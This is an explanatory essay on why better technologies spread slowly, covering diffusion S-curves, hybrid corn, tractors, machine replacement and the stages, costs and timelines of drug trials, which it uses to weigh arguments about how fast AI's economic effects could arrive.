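# Why better technologies spread slowly: driverless cars, new medicines and what they imply for a fast AI takeoff

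## How new technologies spread and what slows them

Diffusion is the spread of a new technology through a population of people, firms or countries. Researchers have studied it in many cases, from seed corn to video recorders. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), a survey of that work, starts from two features of diffusion that the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg noted in 1976. Diffusion looks slow overall, and its speed differs widely from one invention to the next. In the United States, the clothes washer took over forty years to go from a quarter of households to three quarters, while colour television and the video recorder each took under ten.

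Many new products spread slowly because they are no better than what people already have. It is harder to explain why technologies that outperform the old ones can still take years or decades to reach general use. New medicines often follow this pattern, and driverless cars may be following it now. People disagree about whether advanced AI will follow it too. How fast AI changes the world depends on how fast people adopt it as well as on how fast it improves.

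### From invention to general use

Much of the confusion about how fast a technology spreads comes from treating four different events as one. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish these events for AI. Invention is developing a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Innovation is making a product that people or firms can use, such as a code editor with a built-in language model. Adoption is one person, team or firm deciding to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it can require changes to firms, laws and social norms if the technology is disruptive enough.

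The stages also need different measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk on the same work, Narayanan matches inventions with benchmarks (standard tests of ability), products with uplift studies (trials of how much better people work with the product than without it), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence of progress in invention, but on its own it is weak evidence that anyone has a usable product, let alone that people are using it.

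Hall notes that many scholars have criticised the linear sequence as too simple, because use feeds back into design. Rosenberg's leading example was the Boeing 747, whose makers stretched the airframe as they gained experience with it. The web also improved greatly after the first browser. Late adopters therefore often buy a better product than early adopters did, which is one reason they wait.

Adoption also differs from intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology once they have it. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that a count of adopters treats a company the same whether one worker has the new tool or all of them do. In their example, the number of credit card transactions per person equals the share of people with a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. Either factor can grow while the other stays constant.

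Many people can use a technology while using it for only a small part of their work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old by AI standards, but the 40% figure alone would have greatly overstated how far AI had spread into the economy at the time.

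### The S-curve

Plot the share of adopters against time and the result is usually an S: slow at first, fast in the middle, slow again near the top. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the proportion of potential users who have adopted by time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling where adoption finally settles, which may be 100% or well below it. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The Greek letter κ (kappa) is the speed, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

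κ determines how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. Adoption is at 10% of K when e^(−κ(t − t0)) equals 9, which makes the denominator 10. This happens ln(9)/κ, or about 2.2/κ, years before the midpoint. The curve is symmetric, so adoption reaches 90% of K equally long after the midpoint, and the full rise takes about 4.4/κ years. At κ = 0.5, that is about 8.8 years.

The speed of adoption is κ × share × (1 − share/K), so it depends on how many people have already adopted and how far adoption is from its ceiling, K. With κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, adoption grows by only half a percentage point a year when it is at 1%, and by 12.5 points a year at the midpoint. Getting from 1% to 10% takes 4.8 years, so a technology can look like a failure for years even when its adoption is following this curve exactly.

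It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that fast early growth will lead to wide adoption. Early growth is very weak evidence of where adoption will stop, because the curve is almost purely exponential far below its midpoint (about 65% growth a year at κ = 0.5). In that stretch, a technology with a ceiling of 20% can produce the same numbers as one with a ceiling of 100%.

Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites one study of 21 innovations in which going from 10% to 90% diffusion took 15 years, and another of 265 in which it mostly took 15 to 30 years. Those times correspond to a κ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3.

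The economist Zvi Griliches fitted the logistic formula to the spread of hybrid corn across American states, but in *Hybrid Corn* (1957) he calls his growth curves only a "summary device", a somewhat more sophisticated kind of average. The formula fits counts of adopters well, but much less well when the measure includes intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, using measures such as electricity output or card transactions per head, in which the logistic fitted poorly in 53% of cases. The most common problem was a ceiling that kept rising. People who already had electricity kept finding new uses for it, so a forecaster who had fixed the ceiling, K, in advance would have guessed too low.

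### Two explanations for one shape

One group of models, called epidemic models, explains the S-shaped curve of adoption by the spread of information. People cannot adopt a technology they have not heard of or do not understand, and they learn about it mostly from those who already use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. It speeds up as users multiply and more people hear about the technology each year, then slows when almost everyone knows about it.

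The best-known version comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, whose *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) ties the timing of a first purchase to the number of previous buyers. In his model, some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate, and the imitators become more likely to buy as the number of owners grows. Without the first group, the model reduces to the logistic curve. Bass tested it on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the timing and size of peak sales well. Hall adds that, in later estimates, word of mouth played a much bigger part than the mass media.

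Threshold models, which economists also call probit models, can explain slow adoption even when everyone knows about the technology. People differ in what they would gain from it, and each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a machine is priced at $100,000 and most of a thousand firms would save around $50,000 by using it, while a few would save far more and a few far less. At first only the few firms with the largest savings buy it. As the price falls through the middle of the range, each cut brings in many more firms, and once the machine is cheap only firms with little use for it are left, so adoption again follows an S-curve.

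The two accounts imply different remedies. Publicity speeds up adoption when a technology spreads like an epidemic, but it won't sway a firm that has calculated that the machine doesn't pay. A subsidy can sway that firm, but it doesn't help when the obstacle is that people haven't heard of the technology. Both processes produce the same shape of curve, so the curve alone cannot show which is at work, and in most real cases both probably are.

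*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) describes an early study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Mansfield let the rate of adoption depend on the share of firms that had already adopted, how quickly the investment paid for itself and how large it was relative to a firm's assets. The time until half the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they paid for themselves quickly and more slowly when they required a large investment. The sample was small, and dropping a single outlier (tin cans) changed the size of the estimated effects but not their direction.

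Sociologists have cast the net wider. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* popularised the field, named five attributes of a technology that influence potential adopters, and Hall summarises them:

- relative advantage over what it replaces
- compatibility with existing habits and social norms
- complexity
- trialability, or how easily someone can test it before committing
- observability, or how easily someone can judge it after the test

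Rogers also asked who makes the decision, since an individual, a committee and a central authority will move at different speeds.

The last attribute on the list is a problem for technologies whose main selling point is safety. Anyone can try a ride in a driverless car, but no passenger can tell from one uneventful trip whether such cars crash less often than human drivers. A patient who recovers after taking a new drug cannot know whether the drug caused the recovery. In both cases, the evidence comes only from large numbers of trips or patients, and someone has to collect it.

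### What counts as friction

Friction here means anything that delays the use of a technology after it is available and worth its cost to the user. Hall observes that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and adopting later. Most of the costs come at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits arrive over years and may be smaller than expected. Someone who waits for a lower price, a better model or the old machine to wear out may therefore be making a good decision. That kind of delay doesn't count as friction, even though it can last decades.

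A long S-curve of adoption does not prove that friction slowed a technology's spread. Manuelli and Seshadri show this with the American farm tractor, long a standard example of puzzlingly slow adoption. They built a model in which farmers face no obstacles and can rent any machine at the market rate, then put in the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960. The model reproduced the S-curve of tractor adoption. Tractors kept improving, and horses stayed competitive until farm wages rose in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri acknowledge that they took the price and quality of tractors as given, so the model does not explain whatever held back the improvement of the tractor itself.

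Where friction exists, four kinds matter most for medicines, driverless cars and AI. The first is the time it takes to prove that a product works and is safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a product that was used with too little proof. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In working hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. A longer trial would rightly have delayed that tool. But nobody knows beforehand which products deserve the delay, so good products are delayed too.

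Even when a product's merits are no longer in doubt, a regulator or local council can withhold permission for it. Hall gives the example of plastic plumbing pipe, which lowers the cost of building but spread slowly in many places because of existing building codes. New technologies also depend on acceptance by the public and by particular communities. Rogers described places where a strong traditional distinction between the qualities of hot and cold water discouraged people from boiling their drinking water, a very simple way to prevent diarrhoeal disease.

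Reorganisation, the last of the four, is the change an organisation must make to itself before it can benefit from a technology. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign whole buildings to get the benefit of electric power. Reorganisation is a borderline case under the definition, because retraining and redesign cost money and could be counted as part of the technology's price. A firm that holds back would then just be deciding that the full price is too high. But reorganisation also takes time, even when a firm is willing to pay the full price immediately.

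### Better for whom, and since when

All of this assumes that the new technology is better, which depends on what is measured, for whom and when. A driverless taxi might injure fewer people per mile but cost more and take longer to arrive. It might benefit passengers but put taxi drivers out of work. The old technology can also improve under competition, which can slow the spread of its successor. Hall cites the rapid productivity gains of sailing ships during the nineteenth century as an example of this "last gasp".

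The length of the delay depends most on when we start counting. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) shows that the tractor began with a much narrower range of uses than it has today, when it does nearly every field operation on nearly every crop. The early tractor was not better for a farmer whose crop it could not yet handle, so the years before it could do the job shouldn't be counted as reluctance on his part. Likewise, Iowa's farmers went from planting 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 to 90% in 1940, but breeders had been working on the idea since 1908.

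### The question for AI

A fast takeoff is a period of months or a few years in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, with similarly large effects on the world. (Marketing researchers use "take-off" differently, for the point at which a product's adoption curve turns sharply upward.) This definition of a fast takeoff covers both a rise in ability, which belongs to the invention stage, and effects that mostly require products, users and changed organisations.

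Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity, argue that the delays that slowed earlier technologies will slow AI too. They reject a fast takeoff and expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. Their reasoning is strongest where AI has to be adopted by the same hospitals and firms, and approved by the same regulators, as earlier technologies. It is weaker for what a single developer can do with its own system, because nobody else has to adopt it. The dispute is over how much of what AI could do requires wider adoption, and how long the delays last where it does.

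## Slow adoption caused by cost, old equipment and waiting

Waiting to buy a new technology can be sensible, so anyone who claims that friction held it back first has to show that the people who didn't buy it were wrong to wait. Even if every user buys at the best time for them, those times can be decades apart, because users differ in how old their equipment is and how much they would gain by switching.

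A new technology may also suit only some users at first. Gross found that early tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they could do. A national count of tractors in those years therefore mixes farms where a tractor was already profitable with farms for which nobody yet made a suitable one.

### When to replace a working machine

The money a firm has already spent on a machine is a sunk cost, which means the firm can't get it back. The firm should therefore compare the cost of running the old machine with the cost of buying and running the new one.

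Suppose the old machine has no resale value. It costs $30,000 to run this year, and repairs add $3,000 to the bill every year after that. A new machine costs $200,000, lasts ten years and costs $20,000 a year to run. To compare a one-off price with a yearly bill, the firm spreads the price over the machine's life:

yearly cost of the purchase = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−N))

Here r is the interest rate and N is the number of years the machine lasts. At 8% interest, the purchase costs about $29,800 a year, which brings the full cost of the new machine to about $49,800 a year. The new machine is a third cheaper to run, but switching to it would lose the firm almost $20,000 this year. Switching saves money after seven years, when the old machine's annual cost reaches $51,000.

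A new firm has no old machine to keep using. If a machine of the old type costs $150,000 new and also lasts ten years, its full cost is at least $52,400 a year, so the new firm buys the new technology immediately. Both firms decided correctly, though an observer might think the older firm was backward.

The replacement date is sensitive to each of the numbers:

| Change to the example | Full yearly cost of the new machine | Firm replaces the old one after |
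| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $49,800 | 7 years |
| New machine costs $150,000 | $42,400 | 5 years |
| Interest rate is 4% | $44,700 | 5 years |
| New machine costs $10,000 a year to run | $39,800 | 4 years |
| Higher wages add $12,000 a year to running the old machine and $2,000 to running the new one | $51,800 | 4 years |

Higher wages make both the old machine and its replacement more expensive, but they lead a firm to switch sooner because the old machine needs more labour. Across an industry, some machines are nearly new and others are nearly worn out, so firms would replace them over many years even if they faced no obstacles.

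Expected improvements can delay the purchase further. Suppose the seven years have passed, and the firm hears that the price might fall to $160,000 next year. Waiting a year costs $1,200, the difference between the old machine's $51,000 bill and the new machine's full cost of $49,800. If the price falls, waiting saves about $6,000 a year for nine years, worth about $37,000 at 8% interest. The firm should wait even if the chance of the price cut is only 1 in 20.

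Even a small chance of a price cut can justify waiting, because a firm can still buy next year but can't undo a purchase. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open the option value of waiting. It doesn't justify waiting forever, because the old machine keeps getting more expensive to run. If the price hasn't been cut after a year, waiting another year costs $4,200, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut is above about 11%.

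### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is the classic test of whether profit can explain slow adoption. Seed companies produce the seed by crossing inbred lines, and farmers have to buy new seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less.

Griliches fitted his curves to 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He compared when each curve reached 10% of its ceiling, how fast it rose and how high the ceiling was, meaning the final share of corn acreage planted with hybrids. Iowa reached 10% of its ceiling in about 1936 and 90% just over four years later, and ended with hybrids on all its corn. Georgia didn't reach 10% until about 1948, and its fitted curve takes nearly nine more years to reach 90%. Georgia's ceiling was only 80% of the acreage, and Louisiana's was 53%.

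Much of Georgia's delay in adopting hybrid corn came from the supply of seed rather than from its farmers. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to develop separate varieties for each region. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies first entered the areas with the most corn per acre of farmland, where they expected the largest profits. The rank correlation between this density and the date of entry was 0.7, and it rose to 0.9 when he left out the Southeast, where public research stations produced useful results late and private seed companies faced obstacles. Friction may therefore explain part of the delay, even in a case that economists often use to show the power of profit.

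Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Griliches put the yield advantage of hybrids over older varieties at about 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels per acre was largest where yields were already high. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only four on an acre that yields 20. Yields before hybrids and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states in how fast farmers switched, and about 70% of the variation in the share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids. Some farms grew corn only to feed the household, a cow and a few chickens, so they had no use for a bigger crop and often no better use for the land that a higher yield would have freed.

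These results show that farmers respond to profit, but not that they adopted hybrid seed as soon as it was profitable. Griliches estimated that the extra cost of hybrid seed in Kansas brought a return of 300 to 1,000%, so cost alone can't explain a wait of several years. His explanation was that farmers needed time to convince themselves that hybrids were better, and noticed a large gain sooner than a small one. Almost no farmers planted their whole crop with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. This kind of delay, caused by lack of information, gets shorter as the gain gets larger.

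Rural sociologists studied individual farmers instead, and put more weight on their attitudes. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, who examined two communities in Iowa, described late adopters as irrational and bound by tradition. Griliches answered that personality and education may well determine which farmers in an area adopt hybrid corn first, but vary too little between areas to explain why Iowa was faster than Alabama. Adding an index of living standards to his analysis of adoption speed made no significant difference. He conceded that the two explanations were hard to separate, since poverty and low corn yields went together in most of the country. But on the western fringe of the Corn Belt, where yields were low and people weren't especially poor, hybrids also spread slowly.

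Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, disputes both sides' assumption that hybrids were worth buying from the start. Hybrid seed cost about $2 per acre planted in the early 1930s, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed more than six extra bushels per acre to recover the cost. In Iowa's field trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded only about 9% more than the older varieties, which meant less than four extra bushels for a typical farmer and perhaps six for the best. On these figures, farmers who refused hybrids were right. But the conclusion depends heavily on the price of corn, and Sutch uses a Depression price. At twice that price, just over three extra bushels would have been enough.

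In the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, and their share of the state's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the next year. Sutch argues that farmers first bought hybrids for their drought resistance, and that seed companies then used the profits to breed varieties that were also profitable to grow in normal years. Meyers and Rhode (2020) object that there is little statistical evidence that drought tolerance was a major reason for adoption. It is less controversial that the product itself was changing. Looking back on his work, Griliches also named hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major reasons for their spread.

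### Tractors

The slow spread of tractors seems harder to explain if farmers acted sensibly. Farmers bought far more tractors in the 1940s and 1950s than in the 1920s, even though the real price was about the same.

A tractor's price does not reflect the changes in quality and wages that drive adoption in Manuelli and Seshadri's model. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. That doubling raised the cost of using horses more than the cost of using tractors, because horses took more labour. The model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages stay at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade if quality does.

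Their model also includes a version of the option value of waiting, even though every farmer in it rents. Leaving aside fuel and repairs, the rent on a tractor for one year is:

rent = price now − price of the same tractor next year / (1 + r)

If everyone expects new tractors to become cheaper, a tractor bought today will lose more of its value by next year, and its owner has to charge a higher rent to cover the loss. A farmer who rents instead of buying therefore still pays the cost of adopting too early, as part of the rent.

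The model depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect rental market, which means that no farm is too small to use a tractor and no farmer is too short of credit to get one. The assumption has some basis, since farmers did hire tractor work from each other, but other researchers found signs of obstacles to adoption. Sally Clarke estimated that for every farmer in the Corn Belt who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one and hadn't, and imperfect credit markets account for part of the gap. Warren Whatley found that the way tenant plantations were organised discouraged their owners from adopting tractors.

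The model's close fit is also less impressive than it seems, because Manuelli and Seshadri choose its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. The test is how well it predicts the years in between. It does very well on tractors, but after 1940 it predicts a steeper fall in the number of horses than happened. Perhaps farmers kept the horses they already owned, much as the firm in the example kept its old machine. Even a good fit to the national curve is weak evidence that no farmer was held back, because a model of total demand can be roughly right while many farmers buy too late.

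### How to tell friction from sensible delay

If the firm in the example had replaced its machine after ten years, only the last three would count as friction. Researchers can see when people adopt a technology, but they usually have to estimate when adoption became profitable, as Manuelli and Seshadri did with their model. More direct tests also exist.

Researchers can test whether rules slow adoption by comparing places that have different rules but similar costs. If building codes hold back plastic pipe, it should spread faster in towns that allow it than in neighbouring towns that don't. Researchers can compare the spread of driverless cars in permissive and restrictive states in the same way. But places with different rules often differ in other ways too. Seed companies faced obstacles in the Southeast, but they also had a smaller market there, so the obstacles don't explain the whole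 delay. Places on either side of a border make a better comparison because their wages, prices and soils are usually similar.

Costs and quality tend to change gradually, so if adoption jumps just after a ban ends, the ban was probably holding it back. If adoption doesn't change, something else was the bottleneck. But a jump on its own proves little, because adoption can also surge when no rule has changed, as it did with hybrid corn in Iowa in 1937. That surge followed a drought and heavy promotion of hybrids in the Department of Agriculture's 1936 yearbook, and Sutch finds it hard to say how much each contributed. To separate the effect of a rule from the effects of other events, researchers need to know what happened over the same period in places where the rule stayed the same.

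The most direct evidence that an obstacle is slowing adoption is people who would pay the full price but aren't allowed to buy. They may apply for permits that a council refuses, or travel to another state where the product is legal. Someone who is waiting sensibly, by contrast, could buy today and chooses not to. Clarke's farmers are harder to classify, because no law stopped them from buying a tractor, but a bank may have refused to lend them the money. Researchers can find out what is holding buyers back by removing one obstacle at a time and seeing who then adopts.

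According to Sutch, salesmen for Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest producer of hybrid seed, gave reluctant farmers enough free seed to plant half their acreage, in exchange for half of any extra crop it produced. Although the farmers risked no money on the seed, it often took several years to persuade them that the higher yields weren't a fluke. Doubt about the evidence, rather than the price of the seed, can explain this delay.

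## How a new medicine is tested and approved

A farmer could try hybrid corn on part of his land, but one patient's recovery can't show whether a new medicine works. In the United States, a company therefore has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. The median time from the first test in a person to approval reached 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers and collects data on the industry.

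### The steps

Take a pill meant to prevent heart attacks. Researchers first look for a target, which is something in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on. They then make and screen compounds until they find one worth developing, and test it in cells and animals to see whether it is safe enough to give to people. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* puts discovery at 4.5 years and these preclinical tests at one year, though the figures are old. Of every 10,000 substances that chemists make, only one or two become medicines, according to an industry estimate in *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*

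The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the pill in people. At this point, the reviewers mainly want to protect the volunteers' safety and rights (Code of Federal Regulations, *General principles of the IND submission*, 2011). The company can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so getting permission causes little delay.

Human testing has three phases. The participant numbers here come from the federal rules in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. In phase 1, the company gives the pill to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, it gives the pill to up to several hundred patients to find out whether it seems to work. Heart attacks are too rare to be a useful measure in a group that size, so the company might measure cholesterol instead. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate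 endpoint.

Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients, and the company can count actual heart attacks. This phase includes the pivotal trial, the large trial on which the FDA mainly bases its decision. A drug can do well on a surrogate endpoint and still fail at this stage. Pelacarsen, from the Swiss company Novartis, lowers the blood level of a particle that carries cholesterol. But in September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug hadn't reduced major heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

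If the pivotal trial succeeds, the company sends the FDA an application containing all its results, and the reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The table below gives rough numbers for each step. The durations of the three phases and the review are for 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates are averages for 2014 to 2023 from Aitken (2024), in *Evolution of drug development*. The costs are only illustrations, based on an estimate by Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, that drug companies spend about $6,475 on research and development for each extra month one patient spends in a trial.

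| Step | People | Time | Share that succeed | Illustrative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and preclinical tests | None | 5.5 years | Very few | Included in the trial costs |
| Permission to test in people | None | 30 days | – | – |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | 2.3 years | 52% | $1 million (50 people for 3 months) |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 39% | $23 million (300 people for 12 months) |
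| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | 64% | $117 million (1,000 people for 18 months) |
| FDA review | None | 1.3 years | 86% | – |

The illustrative costs add up to $141 million, close to the median of $150 million that Mulcahy and colleagues estimate companies spend directly on an approved medicine. Their monthly rate spreads laboratory and office costs over all patients, so it probably understates the cost of the small early trials.

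### How many candidates succeed

About one in eight candidates that enter phase 1 is approved, but the figure depends heavily on how researchers count. The largest study, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), used 406,038 entries of trial data from 2000 to 2015. It followed each combination of a drug and a disease from one phase to the next, and found that 13.8% reached approval.

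Wong and colleagues got 6.9% from the same data when they used earlier researchers' method, which counts only the moves between phases that appear in the records. The two estimates differ because some trials are missing from the records. If a drug appears in phase 3 with no recorded phase 2 trial, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed phase 2, while the older method leaves that success out.

Their success rates of 66.4% for phase 1, 58.3% for phase 2 and 59.0% for phase 3 and review combined multiply to 23%, well above their overall rate of 13.8%. The figures differ because a drug counts as having passed phase 1 once it enters phase 2, even if its later trials were still running in 2015, whereas the overall rate leaves out every unfinished programme. Many of those programmes had already passed a phase, so leaving them out probably makes 13.8% too low.

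The approval rate depends even more on the disease than on the method. Only 3.4% of cancer programmes led to approval, against 25.5% for heart and circulatory disease and 33.4% for vaccines against infections. The heart pill would start with about a one in four chance of approval. Cancer makes up 42% of programmes and pulls the average down, partly because companies often test one drug against many cancers. A company that tests a drug against ten cancers and wins approval for one records nine failures, although patients have gained a medicine.

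Most failures are biological, meaning that the drug doesn't work well enough or is unsafe, though companies also drop some candidates for commercial reasons. *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology. It also finds that between 80% and 91% of candidates have failed in human trials since the 1960s, while the tools for finding and making drugs have improved greatly.

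### What a new medicine costs

Most of the cost of a new medicine is money spent on other medicines that failed. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate that the median direct spending on a new medicine is $150 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raises this to $193 million. Adding the cost of failures raises it to $708 million.

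The most quoted estimates are much higher. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) surveyed ten drug companies about 106 randomly chosen drugs. They found an average cost per approved medicine of $1.4 billion in 2013 dollars, including spending on drugs that failed. Adding a cost of capital of 10.5% a year brought the total to $2.6 billion, or about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars.

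*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public data instead and found a mean of $1.3 billion and a median of $985 million. It also used a 10.5% annual cost of capital, according to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, which reused its data. The cost of capital therefore doesn't explain the gap.

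About a fifth of the gap between $985 million and $2.8 billion arises because the first figure is a median and the second is a mean, which a few very expensive drugs pull far above the median. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of companies and from assumptions about failure. Wouters and his coauthors found figures for only 63 of the 355 medicines that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that the large companies DiMasi studied ran more expensive trials, and that his team assumed lower success rates. With a lower success rate, the estimate for each approved medicine includes the cost of more failures.

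DiMasi's figures are also harder to trust, because companies supplied them in confidence and nobody else can check them. Mulcahy and colleagues used public accounts from 268 companies, including the largest, and found a mean of only $1.31 billion. They assumed a lower cost of capital, 8.1% a year, but raising it to 11% increases their mean only to $1.51 billion. So it seems unlikely that Wouters's estimate is low only because his companies were small.

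### Why rare outcomes need thousands of patients

In the pivotal trial of the heart pill, the company assigns patients at random to the pill or to a placebo, a pill with no drug in it. Suppose 4% of patients on the placebo have a heart attack within two years, and the pill cuts this by a fifth, to 3.2%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the company would expect 40 heart attacks in the placebo group and 32 in the pill group. But chance alone typically makes two such groups differ by about eight heart attacks, so this result would be very weak evidence that the pill works.

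A bigger trial helps because the expected difference grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of patients who have a heart attack without and with the pill. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when the pill does nothing to 5%. The 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Putting in 4% and 3.2% gives about 11,400 patients per group, or 22,800 in total. The company would then expect 456 heart attacks without the pill and 365 with it. The difference of 91 is more than three times the typical chance variation, which is now 28.

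Small changes to the example make a large difference to the size of the trial:

| Trial | Heart attacks without the pill | With the pill | Patients needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example, two years | 4% | 3.2% | 22,800 |
| One year instead of two | 2% | 1.6% | 46,400 |
| Four years instead of two | 8% | 6.4% | 11,000 |
| Pill half as effective | 4% | 3.6% | 96,000 |
| Pill twice as effective | 4% | 2.4% | 5,100 |
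| Outcome ten times as common | 40% | 32% | 1,500 |

Testing a pill that is half as effective takes about four times as many patients. The company can shorten the trial, but halving the follow-up roughly doubles the number of patients it needs. It can recruit fewer patients if it chooses people at high risk, because they have more heart attacks. Novartis, for example, tested pelacarsen in patients with a genetic risk factor.

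### Where the ten years go

We can roughly estimate from published figures how much of the ten years goes to waiting for biological effects, recruiting participants, paperwork and review, but no source gives a neat breakdown.

Recruitment probably takes the most time. The median trial took 16.3 months to enrol its patients in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). At that pace, enrolling three trials in a row would take 4.1 years. The gaps between trials, while companies study results, make decisions and find money and staff, took 17 months in 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. They grew by three months in 2025, according to its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Wong and colleagues assume that preparing the application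 takes about six months.

| Use of time | Years |
| --- | --- |
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 4.1 |
| Gaps between trials | 1.7 |
| Preparing the application | 0.5 |
| FDA review | 1.3 |
| Remainder: treating and observing patients after recruitment ends, and analysing the results | 2.4 |
| Total | 10.0 |

This budget is approximate, because its figures come from different sets of medicines and medians don't have to add up. Phase 1 trials may well recruit faster than the median. If recruiting for phase 1 took only six months, total recruitment time would fall to 3.2 years and the remainder would rise to 3.3.

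The remainder is the best available estimate of how long companies wait for biology, meaning for a disease to progress enough that a drug's effect can show. The estimate is on the low side because some of this waiting happens during recruitment. By the time the last patient joins a trial, the first has usually been in it for more than a year. The wait varies widely between diseases. An antibiotic can show its effect within days or weeks, while the heart pill needs two years in phase 3 alone. Biology also causes much of the recruiting time, because effects are small and outcomes rare, so companies need many patients.

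The FDA's review takes only about an eighth of the total. If the agency decided on the day it received the application, the median time would still be 8.7 years. The share is even smaller for cancer drugs. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found a median of 75.4 months for the clinical phase and 6.0 months for the review. But the FDA also affects how long the trials take, because it decides how much evidence to require. Whether it requires too much is a separate dispute.

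The gaps between trials look easiest to shorten, since no patient is waiting for a result during them. They reached 32 months in 2022, during the pandemic, and fell by more than a year within two years. Total development time fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10. Part of that rise came from cancer trials making up a larger share of the total in 2025. They enrolled patients faster than before, but still more slowly than most trials.

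Some medicines take longer because companies begin testing before the underlying science is mature. *Timelines of translational science* looked at 102 medicines that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. Those whose trials began before the science had matured spent an average of 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 years for those whose trials began afterward.

### How long trials steer research

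Long trials also affect which medicines companies try to develop. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin. A medicine that reaches the market eight years after filing has 12 years of protected sales left, while one that takes 16 years has only four, unless the company gets an extension.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, argue that this fixed term makes companies avoid projects with long trials. Companies may also give too little weight to distant profits. To test the argument, the economists compared cancer treatments that are otherwise similar but need trials of different lengths. A trial that measures survival has to run until enough patients have died, which happens much sooner with advanced cancer than with early tumours. Prevention trials take longest of all. They found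 that private companies invest more in the treatments with short trials.

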